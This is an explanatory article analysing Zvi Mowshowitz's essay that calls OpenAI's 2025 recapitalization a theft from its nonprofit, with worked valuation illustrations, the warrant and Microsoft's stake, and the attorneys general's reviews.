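# Zvi Mowshowitz's "OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History"

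## What did OpenAI change in October 2025, and what does the post claim?

*OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History* is an essay that the American writer Zvi Mowshowitz published on 31 October 2025 on his Substack newsletter, *Don't Worry About the Vase*, and on the forum LessWrong. Mowshowitz writes long weekly surveys of AI news and had already been covering OpenAI's corporate structure for more than a year.

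OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, began as a charity, and a charity still controls it. On 28 October 2025 it completed a recapitalization, in which its owners exchanged one kind of claim on the company for another. Investors exchanged capped profit shares for ordinary stock, which has no cap. The nonprofit gave up its right to all profits above the caps in return for 26% of the new company, plus a right to more shares if the stock price rises far enough. Zvi argues that this exchange moved hundreds of billions of dollars from the charity to private investors, and he calls it theft. The board approved the deal unanimously, and the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who oversee charities in those states, chose not to object.

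### The capped-profit company

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. Its stated mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI able to do the range of intellectual work that people do, benefits all of humanity. By 2019 its leaders had concluded that they would need billions of dollars for computing power and staff, but a nonprofit can't raise money by selling shares in itself. In March of that year OpenAI (2019) announced a new subsidiary, OpenAI LP, that could take investors' money but would limit their returns.

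The subsidiary was a limited partnership. The nonprofit controlled it as general partner, and investors and employees were limited partners. Each limited partner could collect profits up to a cap negotiated in advance, and anything the stake earned beyond that belonged to the nonprofit. The cap for first-round investors was 100 times their investment, so $1 million could return at most $100 million (Fortune, August 2024). If that stake had earned $150 million, the last $50 million would have gone to the nonprofit.

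The well-known 100x cap applied only to that first round. OpenAI expected to set lower multiples later and negotiated them with each investor. Microsoft, which invested in July 2019, was not part of the first round, and Fortune (2019) reported that OpenAI declined to disclose Microsoft's cap. A LessWrong post, *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, collects the little that became public afterwards. In 2021 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described the cap as being in "single digits now", apparently meaning the cap for new investors. Press reports in 2023 said the caps would rise by 20% a year from 2025, a change that OpenAI had not acknowledged when the post appeared. A cap growing at that rate doubles in just under four years and reaches about six times its starting level after ten, so if the reports were right, the nonprofit's payout was being pushed further into the future each year.

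The nonprofit's above-cap claim would therefore pay nothing if OpenAI was only moderately successful, because investors would never reach their caps. But it would cover most of the money if OpenAI succeeded on the scale its founders talked about. OpenAI wrote in its announcement that it expected, if successful, to generate "orders of magnitude more value" than it would owe to investors and employees. Zvi quotes Greg Brockman, a co-founder and now OpenAI's president, as saying that if the company succeeded, "all but a fraction is returned to the world."

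The caps were terms that each investor had agreed to, so they were more than an aspiration. But defenders of the later deal can point to the 2019 announcement, where OpenAI pledged itself "legally and personally" to the mission but kept the freedom to "update our implementation as the world changes." On that reading, the caps were a means to the mission, and OpenAI could replace them with something that served it equally well. The dispute over the recapitalization is largely about whether a 26% stake and a warrant serve the mission as well as the caps did.

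The structure also gave the nonprofit authority over the business. Only a minority of its board members could hold a financial stake at one time, and only members without a stake could vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission, including payouts. Investors and employees signed paperwork that opened with a purple box warning that the mission came before their returns.

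### From the 2024 plan to the October 2025 deal

In November 2023 the nonprofit's board fired Altman, who returned within days. Less than a year later, OpenAI was planning to end the nonprofit's control. Axios' *Where OpenAI's for-profit switcheroo leaves Sam Altman* (2025) says Altman originally proposed that the for-profit buy its freedom from the nonprofit by giving it a large share of the company. The proposal would also have removed the caps on investors' returns.

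The size of the chunk mattered for legal reasons. Under US tax law, assets given to a charity have to stay in the charitable sector, so a conversion like this generally requires the for-profit to pay fair market value for what it takes over. In a statement to Fortune (2024) that October, board chair Bret Taylor promised that the nonprofit would receive "full value for its current stake". It was less clear who would hold the board to that promise. In *Rose Chan Loui on OpenAI's gambit to ditch its nonprofit*, a podcast interview about the 2024 plan, Chan Loui, a specialist in nonprofit law, pointed out that the employees had all moved to the for-profit side and had a stake in its success, which left few people to stand up for the charity. The interviewers also quoted an unnamed critic who called the plan "the theft of at least the millennium", so the accusation of theft was made well before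 the final deal.

In May 2025, after talks with civic leaders and the two attorneys general, Taylor announced that OpenAI's nonprofit would keep control after all. The for-profit would become a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company whose directors weigh a public purpose named in its charter alongside shareholders' interests. Most of the attention went to the reversal on control, which was real. Axios observed that a future board could in theory fire the leadership again, but added that Altman had made this extremely unlikely in practice.

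OpenAI still planned to remove the profit caps, however. Zvi quotes Altman's letter to employees at length in *OpenAI Claims Nonprofit Will Retain Nominal Control* (2025). Altman wrote that the capped structure had made sense when one AGI effort might dominate, but made less sense in a world with many strong AI companies. OpenAI would move to "a normal capital structure where everyone has stock", and the nonprofit would become a big shareholder. Altman didn't give a figure for its stake, but wrote that independent financial advisers would support the amount.

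On 28 October, Taylor (2025) announced in *Built to benefit everyone* that the nonprofit, now named the OpenAI Foundation, held equity worth about $130 billion in the new company, OpenAI Group PBC. The technology analyst Benedict Evans (2025) listed the other holdings, qualifying the employees' share with "apparently".

| Holder | Share of OpenAI Group PBC | Value at $500 billion |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation (the nonprofit) | 26% | $130 billion |
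| Microsoft | about 27% | $135 billion |
| Employee vehicle | about 26% | about $130 billion |
| Other investors | the rest, about 21% | about $105 billion |

The nonprofit also received a warrant, a right to more shares later if the company meets a stated condition. Taylor mentioned only "a valuation milestone". In fuller wording that Zvi reproduces, OpenAI says the nonprofit will receive "significant additional equity" if the share price rises more than tenfold after 15 years, but doesn't give a number for the equity.

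Microsoft could have held up the conversion, and it won concessions in exchange for letting it proceed. It gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing, and in return OpenAI committed to buy a further $250 billion of services from Azure, Microsoft's cloud business, and extended Microsoft's rights to its models and products through 2032. Zvi suspects that Microsoft also got extra shares. OpenAI had stated that Microsoft's stake was 32.5%, leaving aside recent funding rounds. If that figure ignored the nonprofit's rights, giving the nonprofit 26% should have shrunk Microsoft's stake to 74% of 32.5%, or about 24%, but Microsoft ended up with 27%. Zvi infers that Microsoft may have insisted on owning more than the charity, though he says he has no inside knowledge. This inference is shaky because the 32.5% may already count the nonprofit's new shares and leave out only the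 stock OpenAI sold in those funding rounds, in which case ordinary dilution explains the fall to 27%.

### What Zvi objects to

Zvi had been willing to accept an end to the caps under certain conditions. In his May post, he called the revised plan "not ideal but ultimately acceptable". He granted that the old structure made OpenAI much harder to invest in, and that distributing profits in the normal way could be a fair compromise. But the nonprofit had to keep control that worked in practice, receive a share of profits worth as much as the one it was giving up, and spend the money on its original mission instead of on generic philanthropy or marketing for OpenAI.

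His objection in October is thus mostly about the price. In May he already believed that most of the present value of OpenAI's future profits belonged to the nonprofit, a question he had examined in October 2024 in "The Mask Comes Off: At What Price?". In September 2025, his weekly survey *AI #134* described the pending deal as an attempt to expropriate the nonprofit "in one of the largest thefts in human history". The terms confirmed his fears when they came out. By his account, the nonprofit went from holding most of the profit interests in a company worth over $500 billion to holding about a quarter of the company, a loss he puts at more than $250 billion.

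Zvi puts "potentially" in the title because he allows that the events around the Soviet Union's dissolution may have involved a larger theft. He holds that this is the largest transfer a charity has ever made to private interests "whether or not you agree with the term 'theft'". He uses the term because, he says, OpenAI changed the structure without permission. The nonprofit's board did give permission, so the charge depends on giving its consent little weight. Zvi does give it little weight, describing the board as essentially captured by Altman and noting that the same people sat on the board of the company on the other side of the exchange.

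Much of the press reported the deal as a win for the nonprofit. Zvi compares this to talking a mugger down from all your money to half, then saying the encounter "recapitalized you". You are better off than if the mugger had taken everything, but worse off than before you met him. Zvi thinks reporters compared the deal with OpenAI's 2024 plan, whereas he compares it with what the nonprofit was entitled to under the caps.

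The comparison is fair on that point, though it is harsher on the 2024 plan than the record supports. OpenAI never announced that it would take everything. Axios described a big chunk of the company going to the nonprofit, and Taylor had promised full value. Zvi was the one who forecast that the nonprofit would receive next to nothing. This doesn't make the final deal any better, since a mugging victim loses just as much if the mugger's first demand was milder. The more serious problem with the comparison is that a wallet holds the same amount whether or not the mugging goes ahead, while OpenAI's value may have depended on the conversion. One reader replied under the post that an OpenAI unable to become a normal company would be worth less than the nonprofit's 26%.

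Zvi does not accept that OpenAI needed to do this to raise money. He understands why new investors might refuse a cap, but not why that required lifting the caps on investors who had already agreed to them, including Microsoft, "in exchange for nothing". He also rejects the argument that earlier investors might have demanded refunds, because people who bought in when OpenAI was worth under $200 billion would hardly want their money back at $500 billion.

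Zvi doubts that the nonprofit will spend its money well. Taylor announced an initial commitment of $25 billion to curing diseases and to "AI resilience", which covers technical work to help society withstand the risks of AI. Zvi considers the health work worthy but "highly off mission", and the resilience work so loosely defined that it could be anything from valuable safety research to ordinary charity. He expects much of the money to go back to OpenAI as payment for its services. Still, he says that $25 billion can do a lot if the nonprofit spends it soon.

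Zvi is more positive about the terms on control. He says he is "reasonably happy" that the nonprofit can appoint and remove the company's directors and that its safety committee can halt the release of a model, and he calls these terms better than he expected. He writes that they matter more than the nonprofit's share of the profits if OpenAI honours them in letter and spirit and the nonprofit uses them wisely. His judgment of the whole deal therefore depends on whether the provisions last.

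Mowshowitz doubts that the nonprofit will keep control of OpenAI. He calls a charity's power over a hugely valuable company "unnatural" and expects people with money at stake to keep trying to remove it. The nonprofit has to defeat every attempt, and he thinks that over a long enough period it will fail. In his view, an owner that gives up its financial rights tends to lose control as well.

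## How does the post arrive at a loss of hundreds of billions?

Zvi discusses the size of the loss in only a few paragraphs and doesn't show a calculation. He starts from Bloomberg columnist Matt Levine's estimate that the old profit caps totaled about $272 billion. OpenAI was considering going public at a valuation of $1 trillion, far more than the caps. Zvi adds that OpenAI is still a bet on "extreme upside", meaning that much of its value comes from the chance of enormous success.

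Mowshowitz concludes that most of the company's future profits belonged to the nonprofit before the deal. He leaves the full calculation to others, but writes that the nonprofit lost more than $250 billion even if its new control rights were as strong as its old ones, and that one could plausibly argue for over $500 billion.

Zvi thinks Levine's figure was too low, and he notes that OpenAI has raised more money since. Both points weaken his case, because higher caps leave less for the nonprofit. Levine (2025), in *OpenAI Will Get A Bit More Normal*, calls his account of OpenAI "a dumb simple model", in which different investors have rights to different cash flows from future profits. He writes that every investor had a cap "until recently", which may mean that the newest investors had none. If so, they would have shared the profits above the caps with the nonprofit, and its claim was smaller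 than Zvi assumes.

To show the potential upside, Zvi quotes the journalist Garrison Lovely, who cites an estimate by the University of Virginia economist Anton Korinek, based on standard economic models, that AGI could be worth between $1.25 quadrillion and $71 quadrillion worldwide (a quadrillion is a thousand trillion). Using Korinek's assumptions about OpenAI's share, Lovely calculates a value of $30.9 trillion for the company. Microsoft would receive less than 1% of that, and the nonprofit the overwhelming majority. Lovely says that if these numbers are a fantasy, OpenAI did much to construct it. Altman once said that if OpenAI built AGI it might "capture the light cone of all future value in the universe", and that it would not be okay for one group of investors to have that.

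Zvi dismisses the $30.9 trillion calculation as "deeply silly", partly because each additional dollar of profit is worth less than the one before. He keeps a more modest claim, that most of the money OpenAI makes across its possible futures comes from profits above $1 trillion. His estimate depends mainly on this claim, and he gives no probabilities to support it.

Investors' behavior offers some indirect evidence for it. In late 2024 Chan Loui, the nonprofit law specialist, said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that investors wouldn't bother arguing about the caps if they thought 100 times their money was enough. They evidently saw some chance of reaching their caps. But this doesn't show how large that chance was, and an investor with a low cap would want it removed even if OpenAI were only moderately successful.

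### An illustration of what the nonprofit gave up

A simple calculation, which is an illustration and not part of Zvi's post, shows what his estimate depends on. Let V be the total that OpenAI eventually pays out to all its owners, and let C be the sum of the caps. Under the old structure the nonprofit received whatever was left after the caps, or nothing if V fell short of them:

old claim = max(V − C, 0)

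Under the new structure it receives 26% of everything:

new claim = 0.26 × V

With Levine's $272 billion for C, the two claims are equal when V is about $368 billion. The nonprofit does better with its shares below that value and would have done better with the caps above it. If OpenAI were certain to pay out $500 billion, its valuation at the time of the deal, the old claim would be worth $228 billion and the new one $130 billion. The nonprofit would have lost $98 billion, well short of Zvi's figure. At $1 trillion, the old claim is worth $728 billion and the new one $260 billion, for a loss of $468 billion.

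But nobody knows how much OpenAI will pay out, and a valuation is an average over many possible outcomes. Suppose OpenAI has a 10% chance of paying out $5 trillion and otherwise pays nothing. The average is still $500 billion, so the 26% stake is still worth $130 billion. But the nonprofit's old claim is now worth a tenth of $4,728 billion, or about $473 billion. The loss is $343 billion, more than three times as much as when the payout was certain. The old claim gains value from uncertainty, as a stock option does, because investors under the old structure could collect at most $272 billion however well OpenAI did, so nearly all of a $5 trillion payout would have gone to the nonprofit.

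The table repeats the comparison for caps of $600 billion, in case Levine's figure was much too low. Amounts are in billions of dollars.

| What OpenAI pays out | Old claim, caps of $272 billion | Old claim, caps of $600 billion | New claim (26%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500 billion for certain | 228 | 0 | 130 |
| $1 trillion for certain | 728 | 400 | 260 |
| 50% chance of $1 trillion, otherwise nothing | 364 | 200 | 130 |
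| 10% chance of $5 trillion, otherwise nothing | 473 | 440 | 130 |

With the higher caps, the nonprofit's old and new claims are worth the same if the company pays out about $811 billion. If the company were certain to pay out $500 billion, the nonprofit would have received nothing under the old structure, so the recapitalization would have made it $130 billion richer. But in the last row of the table, the higher caps make little difference, and the nonprofit still loses $310 billion.

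We don't know which figure for the caps is closer to the truth. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Chan Loui for 80,000 Hours, had heard estimates ranging from $200 billion to $1 trillion. Chan Loui leaned towards the top of that range, assuming that Microsoft's cap was 100 times its investment of more than $10 billion. OpenAI declined to disclose Microsoft's cap at the time of the investment, so the true cap may be far lower. But even with caps of $1 trillion, a one-in-ten chance of a $5 trillion payout would make the old claim worth $400 billion, and the loss would be $270 billion.

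Wiblin made the same argument with more extreme numbers. If OpenAI were certain to make $200 billion, he said, the nonprofit would receive basically nothing. If it had a 1% chance of making $100 trillion and otherwise made nothing, the nonprofit's claim would be worth about $1 trillion.

Zvi's lower figure of $250 billion therefore changes little if the caps are wrong, provided OpenAI's value comes mainly from a small chance of gigantic success. It changes much more if OpenAI is likely to become a large but fairly ordinary technology company. For instance, an even chance of $1 trillion gives a loss of $234 billion with Levine's caps but only $70 billion with the higher ones.

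The illustration leaves out several things that would change the estimate in different directions, including the timing of the payments. A valuation already discounts future profits, whereas the caps are undiscounted dollar amounts. If investors collected their $272 billion ten years from now, it would be worth only about $105 billion today at a discount rate of 10% a year, leaving more of the company's present value for the nonprofit. However, if the caps grew by 20% a year, as press reports said they would from 2025, the same investors could collect almost $1.7 trillion after ten years, worth about $650 billion today. The reported change in the caps could matter more than any error in Levine's estimate.

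The calculation also omits dilution. OpenAI will probably sell more shares, which would reduce the nonprofit's 26% stake. This is why Zvi says the stake could be worth "up to" $260 billion after a $1 trillion IPO. But the old structure had a similar problem, since each new investor's capped return would have come out of the profits before the nonprofit received anything.

The nonprofit may also have had a right to some of the profits below the caps. Chan Loui told 80,000 Hours that its interest in the profits was "50ish%", though she seemed unsure. Any such share would make the nonprofit's old claim larger, especially if OpenAI was only moderately successful. She also described a term under which Microsoft and other investors would take no profits from AGI once the nonprofit's board decided OpenAI had reached it. If the term worked that way, the nonprofit had a right to even more in the futures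 that matter most to Zvi's estimate. But later in the interview she described the term more narrowly, as an end to Microsoft's rights to the technology.

On the other side of the comparison, the nonprofit's warrant adds something to the new claim if OpenAI's share price rises more than tenfold.

### The $500 billion correction

When Zvi first published the post, he mistakenly thought the $500 billion valuation covered only what investors and employees owned, not the nonprofit's interest. On that reading, the investors' and employees' 74% would have been worth $500 billion, the whole company about $676 billion, and the nonprofit's 26% about $175 billion.

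Zvi used the $175 billion figure in a side argument about Anthropic, a rival AI company. Aidan McLaughlin, who works at OpenAI, had defended the deal by pointing out that the nonprofit's stake was worth only slightly less than all of Anthropic. Zvi later added a note to the Substack version saying that the $500 billion did include the nonprofit's share, and apologized for the error. The copy of the LessWrong version on the mirror site GreaterWrong still has the $175 billion figure.

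The correction is right, going by OpenAI's numbers. A 26% stake worth $130 billion implies a total of $500 billion, and so does Microsoft's 27% at $135 billion. But Zvi didn't carry the correction through the rest of the post. Near the top, the Substack version still puts the company's value at "well over $500 billion" once you include the nonprofit's interests. He also left his estimates of the loss unchanged.

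The mistake matters for the higher of those estimates. At a total of $500 billion, everyone other than the nonprofit now holds $370 billion. The nonprofit can't have lost more than that, and it lost that much only if investors and employees owned nothing before the deal. For the loss to exceed $500 billion, the company has to be worth more than $676 billion. Zvi's original reading implied a total of $676 billion, but even at that value, the nonprofit lost $500 billion only if the other owners had no prior claim.

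So his "over $500 billion" makes sense only if OpenAI is worth much more than its October 2025 valuation. Zvi may have had the $1 trillion flotation in mind. That's a legitimate way to think about what the nonprofit might eventually miss out on, but in October 2025 the flotation was still a prospect, and nobody had paid that price. Zvi allows that the valuation might reflect uncertainty about whether the conversion would go through, in which case completing it would raise the price.

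### What would a fair stake have been?

If the nonprofit lost $250 billion when OpenAI was worth $500 billion, its old claim was worth $380 billion, so a fair stake in the company would have been 76%. The claims of Microsoft, the other investors and the employees would together have been worth only $120 billion.

That's possible, but only if the potential payouts are very lopsided. With caps of $272 billion, it would take something like a 44% chance that OpenAI pays out $1.1 trillion, and nothing otherwise. With caps of $600 billion, it would take something like a 20% chance of $2.5 trillion.

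Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*, published the week of the deal, attributes a lower number to Zvi. It reports that he argued a transaction at fair market value would leave the nonprofit with over 50% of the shares, and quotes him as saying of the nonprofit, "They shouldn't sell it cheap." Neither the figure nor the quotation is in the "theft" post. They probably come from another of his posts, most likely "The Mask Comes Off: At What Price?", although that post was a year old and Transformer describes its source as a blog post from the previous week.

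If the essay is the source, the figure may not be directly comparable. In 2024 OpenAI planned to remove the nonprofit's control as well as the caps, so a fair price then would have had to cover both. Wiblin told Chan Loui on 80,000 Hours that a controlling stake in a business usually sells at a 20% to 40% premium, and that he could imagine a much larger premium for OpenAI.

The post's argument supports "over 50%" more easily than 76%. Zvi says that most of OpenAI's expected profits lie beyond the first $1 trillion. If he is right, and if the caps add up to less than $1 trillion and every dollar above them goes to the nonprofit, then the nonprofit owned more than half of the expected profits. Half of a $500 billion company is $250 billion, and the nonprofit received $130 billion, so on this reasoning it lost at least $120 billion. That minimum is less than half of Zvi's lower figure.

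The numbers fit together better at a valuation of $1 trillion, where a fair stake of 51% gives a loss of $250 billion and one of 76% gives a loss of $500 billion. So Zvi was probably thinking of a company worth about $1 trillion when he chose his range, though he doesn't say so.

The one piece of documentary evidence against a majority stake is the nonprofit's tax filing, which declared no "controlled entities", according to Transformer's *Is OpenAI being fair to its non-profit?*. Chan Loui took this to mean that the nonprofit probably had a right to no more than 50% of OpenAI's future profits. OpenAI was then worth $157 billion, so the nonprofit's financial claim would have been at most $78.5 billion, excluding any payment for control. At a valuation of $500 billion, the limit would be $250 billion, and the nonprofit could have lost at most $120 billion.

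That reading is hard to reconcile with a right to everything above the caps. Perhaps the tax rules are based on how a company would divide its profits in the year of the filing, when OpenAI's investors were far below their caps. If so, the filing is a poor guide to who would have received the money in the futures Zvi cares about.

Transformer also reported that valuation experts couldn't say whether the nonprofit's assets were worth closer to $1 billion or $100 billion, or anywhere from under 1% to about 64% of the company. The right percentage should have risen as OpenAI's valuation tripled over the following year, because more of the company's value would have been above the existing caps. How far it rose depends on the terms OpenAI gave its newer investors, which are not public.

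## Did the nonprofit have to give up its claim, and was it fairly paid?

OpenAI's main defense of the recapitalization is that it could not raise enough money without it. Its lawyers made this argument to Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, in May 2025, after a group of nonprofits, labor leaders and foundations had petitioned him to protect OpenAI's charitable assets. The lawyers wrote in OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action to Protect the Charitable Nature* (2025) that many potential investors had stayed out of recent funding rounds because the company didn't offer "traditional and easy-to-understand equity interests". Those who did invest had made their funding conditional on a change in OpenAI's structure.

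In *What OpenAI Told California's Attorney General* (2025), Garrison Lovely points out a conflict with Bloomberg's earlier report that OpenAI's October 2024 round was oversubscribed. Both accounts could be true, since some investors can refuse an offer while others ask for more than is available. Lovely also reports firmer evidence for OpenAI's side. SoftBank, which had recently invested $30 billion, could take back $10 billion if the restructuring didn't go ahead.

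Zvi would have lifted the caps only for new investors, and he doubts that earlier ones would have asked for refunds. His point about refunds is weaker than it looks, because an investor deciding whether to take one would consider what the stake would be worth if the conversion failed, and the $500 billion valuation came from people who expected it to succeed. The investors whose money came with conditions are also hard to class as "old" or "new", because they had bargained for a conversion from the start. His argument works better for Microsoft and the earliest investors, who had accepted caps without being promised a conversion. But he concedes that OpenAI may have let itself be put "in a stranglehold" in some other way, and Microsoft did have the power to hold up the deal.

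But a need for ordinary stock doesn't determine how much of it the nonprofit should have received. Someone buying 5% of a $500 billion company pays $25 billion whether the nonprofit owns 26% of it or 60%. OpenAI could have lifted every cap and still given the capped investors fewer shares and the nonprofit more. Microsoft and SoftBank might have refused those terms, and employees might have left over them. That would show that they had bargaining power, but not that 26% was a fair price.

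### What would OpenAI have been worth without the conversion?

Commenters on the post raised a harder objection. One wrote on Substack that nearly all the investment since Altman's brief firing was conditional on OpenAI becoming "some sort of normal company", and that OpenAI would have been "half doomed" without serious changes. Others argued that the $500 billion valuation already assumed a conversion, so the nonprofit may have ended up with a smaller share of a much larger company.

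A 26% stake in a $500 billion company is worth $130 billion. If the nonprofit's old claim was worth half of OpenAI, the new stake is the better deal only if OpenAI would have been worth less than $260 billion without the conversion, a fall of nearly half. The old claim would also lose value faster than the company, because a weaker OpenAI is less likely to exceed the caps.

The earlier illustration, which uses Levine's $272 billion for the caps, shows how much this matters. If OpenAI has a 50% chance of paying out $1 trillion, and staying unconverted would halve that payout, the old claim falls from $364 billion to $114 billion, and the nonprofit is better off with its $130 billion in stock. If OpenAI instead has a 10% chance of paying out $5 trillion, the old claim is still worth about $223 billion after the same halving, so the nonprofit loses by converting.

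OpenAI's past valuations can't settle the question, because investors already expected a conversion when the company was valued at $157 billion in late 2024. Better evidence would be the offers investors made or refused while the caps were in place, or the analyses by the board's financial advisers. The only public market reaction was in Microsoft's shares, which rose about 2% on the day of the announcement, according to Fortune. That added around $80 billion to Microsoft's value, but its shareholders were also reacting to a $250 billion cloud contract and longer access to OpenAI's models.

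Zvi never estimates what OpenAI would have been worth with the caps still in place, or under his own alternative of uncapped shares for new investors only, which might have kept much of the benefit of converting. The commenters don't consider that alternative and compare the deal only with making no change.

Another problem with the commenters' argument is that the nonprofit may have received very little of the value the conversion created, even if it came out ahead. In the case where it gains, OpenAI's value rises from $250 billion to $500 billion, and the nonprofit gets $16 billion of the increase while everyone else gets $234 billion. The nonprofit controlled the company and had to approve the deal, so it could reasonably have asked for more.

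### What is the warrant worth?

The nonprofit's 26% doesn't include its warrant. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the warrant lets the nonprofit buy shares at a set price, and the nonprofit receives more shares the further the share price has risen beyond tenfold when the warrant expires. A tenfold rise over 15 years is 16.6% a year, and from the October 2025 price it would make OpenAI worth about $5 trillion, not counting new shares. At the time, Transformer called the lack of a published share count conspicuous.

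Zvi has "no expectation" that OpenAI will honor the warrant, given what happened to the nonprofit's previous claim. The nonprofit's board is more likely to agree to trade the warrant away, as it did with the above-cap claim, than OpenAI is to simply refuse to pay, which is improbable because the nonprofit controls the company. Under the California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI, the nonprofit must give the state 21 days' notice before it consents to certain changes, but giving up the warrant isn't one of them.

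The first official value for the warrant appears to have come out more than a year after the deal. On 1 December 2026 The New York Times reported on the nonprofit's 2025 tax filing, in an article quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). At the end of 2025 the nonprofit held about $140.2 billion in equity and rights to about $26.8 billion in OpenAI shares. The Times said the 26% stake did not include those rights.

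The rights are almost certainly the warrant. OpenAI has described only one claim on its shares beyond the 26%, and 凤凰网's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), a Chinese report on the filing, refers to the holdings as equity and warrants. If $140.2 billion was still 26% of the company, the warrant was worth another 5%. That brings the nonprofit's compensation to about 31%, well short of the majority stake Zvi argues for. Counting the warrant lowers any estimate of the loss by roughly $25 billion.

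The $26.8 billion also gives a rough estimate of how many shares the warrant covers. Under the standard option-pricing formula, a 15-year right to buy one share at ten times today's price is worth about half of today's share price, assuming the price is very volatile (60% a year) and interest rates are 4%. The warrant would then cover shares equal to about 10% of the company, or about 24% if volatility is 40%. The nonprofit's accountants may have used another method, so the real number could lie outside this range.

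One reader of the post suggested that the board designed the warrant to replace the old 100x cap. The numbers fit for Microsoft, which had invested more than $13 billion, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI restructures under new foundation, Microsoft takes 27 percent stake*. Its $135 billion stake is about ten times that, so another tenfold rise would bring it to 100 times. But the two arrangements pay very differently above that point. If OpenAI's share price rose fiftyfold, making the company worth about $25 trillion, the nonprofit would own 31% to 38% of it on the guesses above, assuming it took its gain in shares and OpenAI issued no others. Under the caps, it would have received about 99% of a payout that size, on Levine's figure.

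OpenAI has become much more valuable since the deal. KTVU's *Live updates* on the 2026 trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit put its value at $852 billion, at which a 26% stake would be worth about $222 billion. The nonprofit may now hold less than that, because OpenAI gives the 26% only as of the closing, and any shares it has sold since then will have diluted the stake. Greg Brockman testified that the nonprofit's stake was worth over $150 billion, according to *Greg Brockman Defends $30B OpenAI Stake*. That would be at least about 18% of the company if he had the $852 billion valuation in mind. The higher valuation fits both Zvi's view that most of the value lay in the upside and the commenters' view that OpenAI needed a normal structure to grow.

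The stock does have one clear advantage over the old claim, which would have paid nothing until investors reached their caps. Taylor stressed that the nonprofit now has a path to major resources "before AGI arrives". The nonprofit had about $14 million on hand at the start of 2025 and gave about $41 million in grants that year. 凤凰网 reported that by December 2026 the nonprofit had approved $1 billion in grants over eight months and paid out several hundred million dollars.

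The share figures leave out the technology, staff and services that OpenAI Group PBC must give the nonprofit for free under the California Department of Justice's memorandum. The nonprofit is entitled to what it reasonably needs for its mission, and its board decides what is reasonable if the two disagree. This partly answers Zvi's worry that the nonprofit's money will flow back to OpenAI as payment for services, though the nonprofit could still fund other charities that then buy OpenAI's services.

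### Did Microsoft receive extra shares?

Zvi bases his suspicion about Microsoft on one sentence he quotes from OpenAI's announcement. OpenAI wrote that Microsoft had held 32.5% "on an as-converted basis", excluding "the impact of OpenAI's recent funding rounds". Zvi's inference holds only if the 32.5% also excludes the nonprofit.

The sentence excludes only the funding rounds, however, not the nonprofit's stake. "As-converted" normally means counting every claim as if it had already become shares, which would include the nonprofit's 26%. On that reading, the funding rounds alone must account for the fall from 32.5% to 27%. OpenAI announced that it was raising $6.6 billion at a valuation of $157 billion in October 2024, and up to $40 billion at $300 billion in March 2025. Selling that much stock would shrink existing stakes by about 4% and then 13%, which takes 32.5% to 27.0%, provided the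 final figure counts all the money promised in the second round. If Zvi were right about the 32.5%, the nonprofit's shares and the funding rounds would both have diluted Microsoft, leaving it with about 20%.

So the arithmetic gives no reason to think that Microsoft took extra shares. Zvi's broader complaint, that past investors received hundreds of billions of dollars "in exchange for nothing", is also too strong in Microsoft's case. According to The Decoder, Microsoft had a claim to about 49% of OpenAI's profits before the deal, up to a cap. It swapped that for 27% without a cap, and gave up its power to block the conversion. The new terms are worse for Microsoft if OpenAI's profits are modest and far better if they are enormous. According to Transformer, Microsoft will also keep receiving about 20% of OpenAI's revenue until an expert panel verifies that OpenAI has built AGI. OpenAI has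 to make those payments before there are any profits for the nonprofit to share in.

### Is "theft" the right word?

Although the accusation confused some readers, one part of OpenAI could steal from another because the two serve different people. Microsoft, employees and other investors own most of the company, while the nonprofit has no owners and holds its assets for the public. Under Delaware law the attorney general represents a charity's beneficiaries, and the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) describes the nonprofit's beneficiaries as "all of humanity".

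OpenAI has itself described the nonprofit's right to profits above the caps as charitable property. Its lawyers told Bonta that the nonprofit's main charitable assets were its "capped and residual equity stakes", and the residual stake was this right. The nonprofit had received the separate capped stake in 2019 for the assets it put into the business, so its old claim was worth more than the above-cap profits alone. OpenAI had also pledged that its assets were "irrevocably dedicated" to its purpose, according to San Jose Inside's *OpenAI Cuts Sweetheart Deal with CA Attorney General*.

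A charity can sell what it owns if it gets a fair price. The groups that petitioned Bonta cite a precedent in the San Francisco Foundation's *Petition Complaint to AG re Open AIs Violations of Charitable Trust*. When nonprofit health providers became for-profit companies in the 1990s, California regulators demanded that the full value of their charitable assets go to independent foundations. By that standard, the complaint against OpenAI is that its nonprofit sold too cheaply to people it should have bargained against. "Breach of duty" would describe this better than "theft", since the board agreed to the sale. It is also hard to accuse any particular director of theft, since most of them are independent and Altman is reportedly taking no equity. But seven of the eight sat on the boards of both the nonprofit and the company, which made it awkward for them to negotiate a price between the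 two.

Zvi writes that both attorneys general found the nonprofit's compensation "adequate", but neither said so publicly. Bonta, California's attorney general, agreed not to object, relying on OpenAI's representation that the deal was "fair or reasonable from a financial point of view" for the nonprofit. That standard is looser than the "full value" Taylor promised in 2024. In the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025), Bonta said he had won concessions to ensure that charitable assets "are used for their intended purpose", which concerns how the nonprofit spends its money, not whether it received enough.

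Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, looked into the price more directly. She hired the investment bank Moelis & Company as an independent financial adviser, and one of her stated aims was to ensure the nonprofit was treated fairly in financial terms. She probably wouldn't have let the deal through if Moelis had told her the price was indefensible. But her announcement contains no valuation, and none of the eight commitments she lists concerns the size of the nonprofit's stake.

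Bonta also kept the option of revisiting the question. He relied solely on information from OpenAI, made his decision conditional on OpenAI having withheld no material facts, and reserved all his rights.

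## How does the post compare with other critiques on control, money and law?

The attorneys general won much more from OpenAI on control than on price. The nonprofit used to manage the business directly. It now holds a special class of stock, Class N, in a company with its own board. Under the California Department of Justice's memorandum, only the nonprofit can appoint the company's directors, and it can remove them. This power comes from the Class N stock, not the nonprofit's 26% stake, so the nonprofit keeps it even if new share sales shrink that stake.

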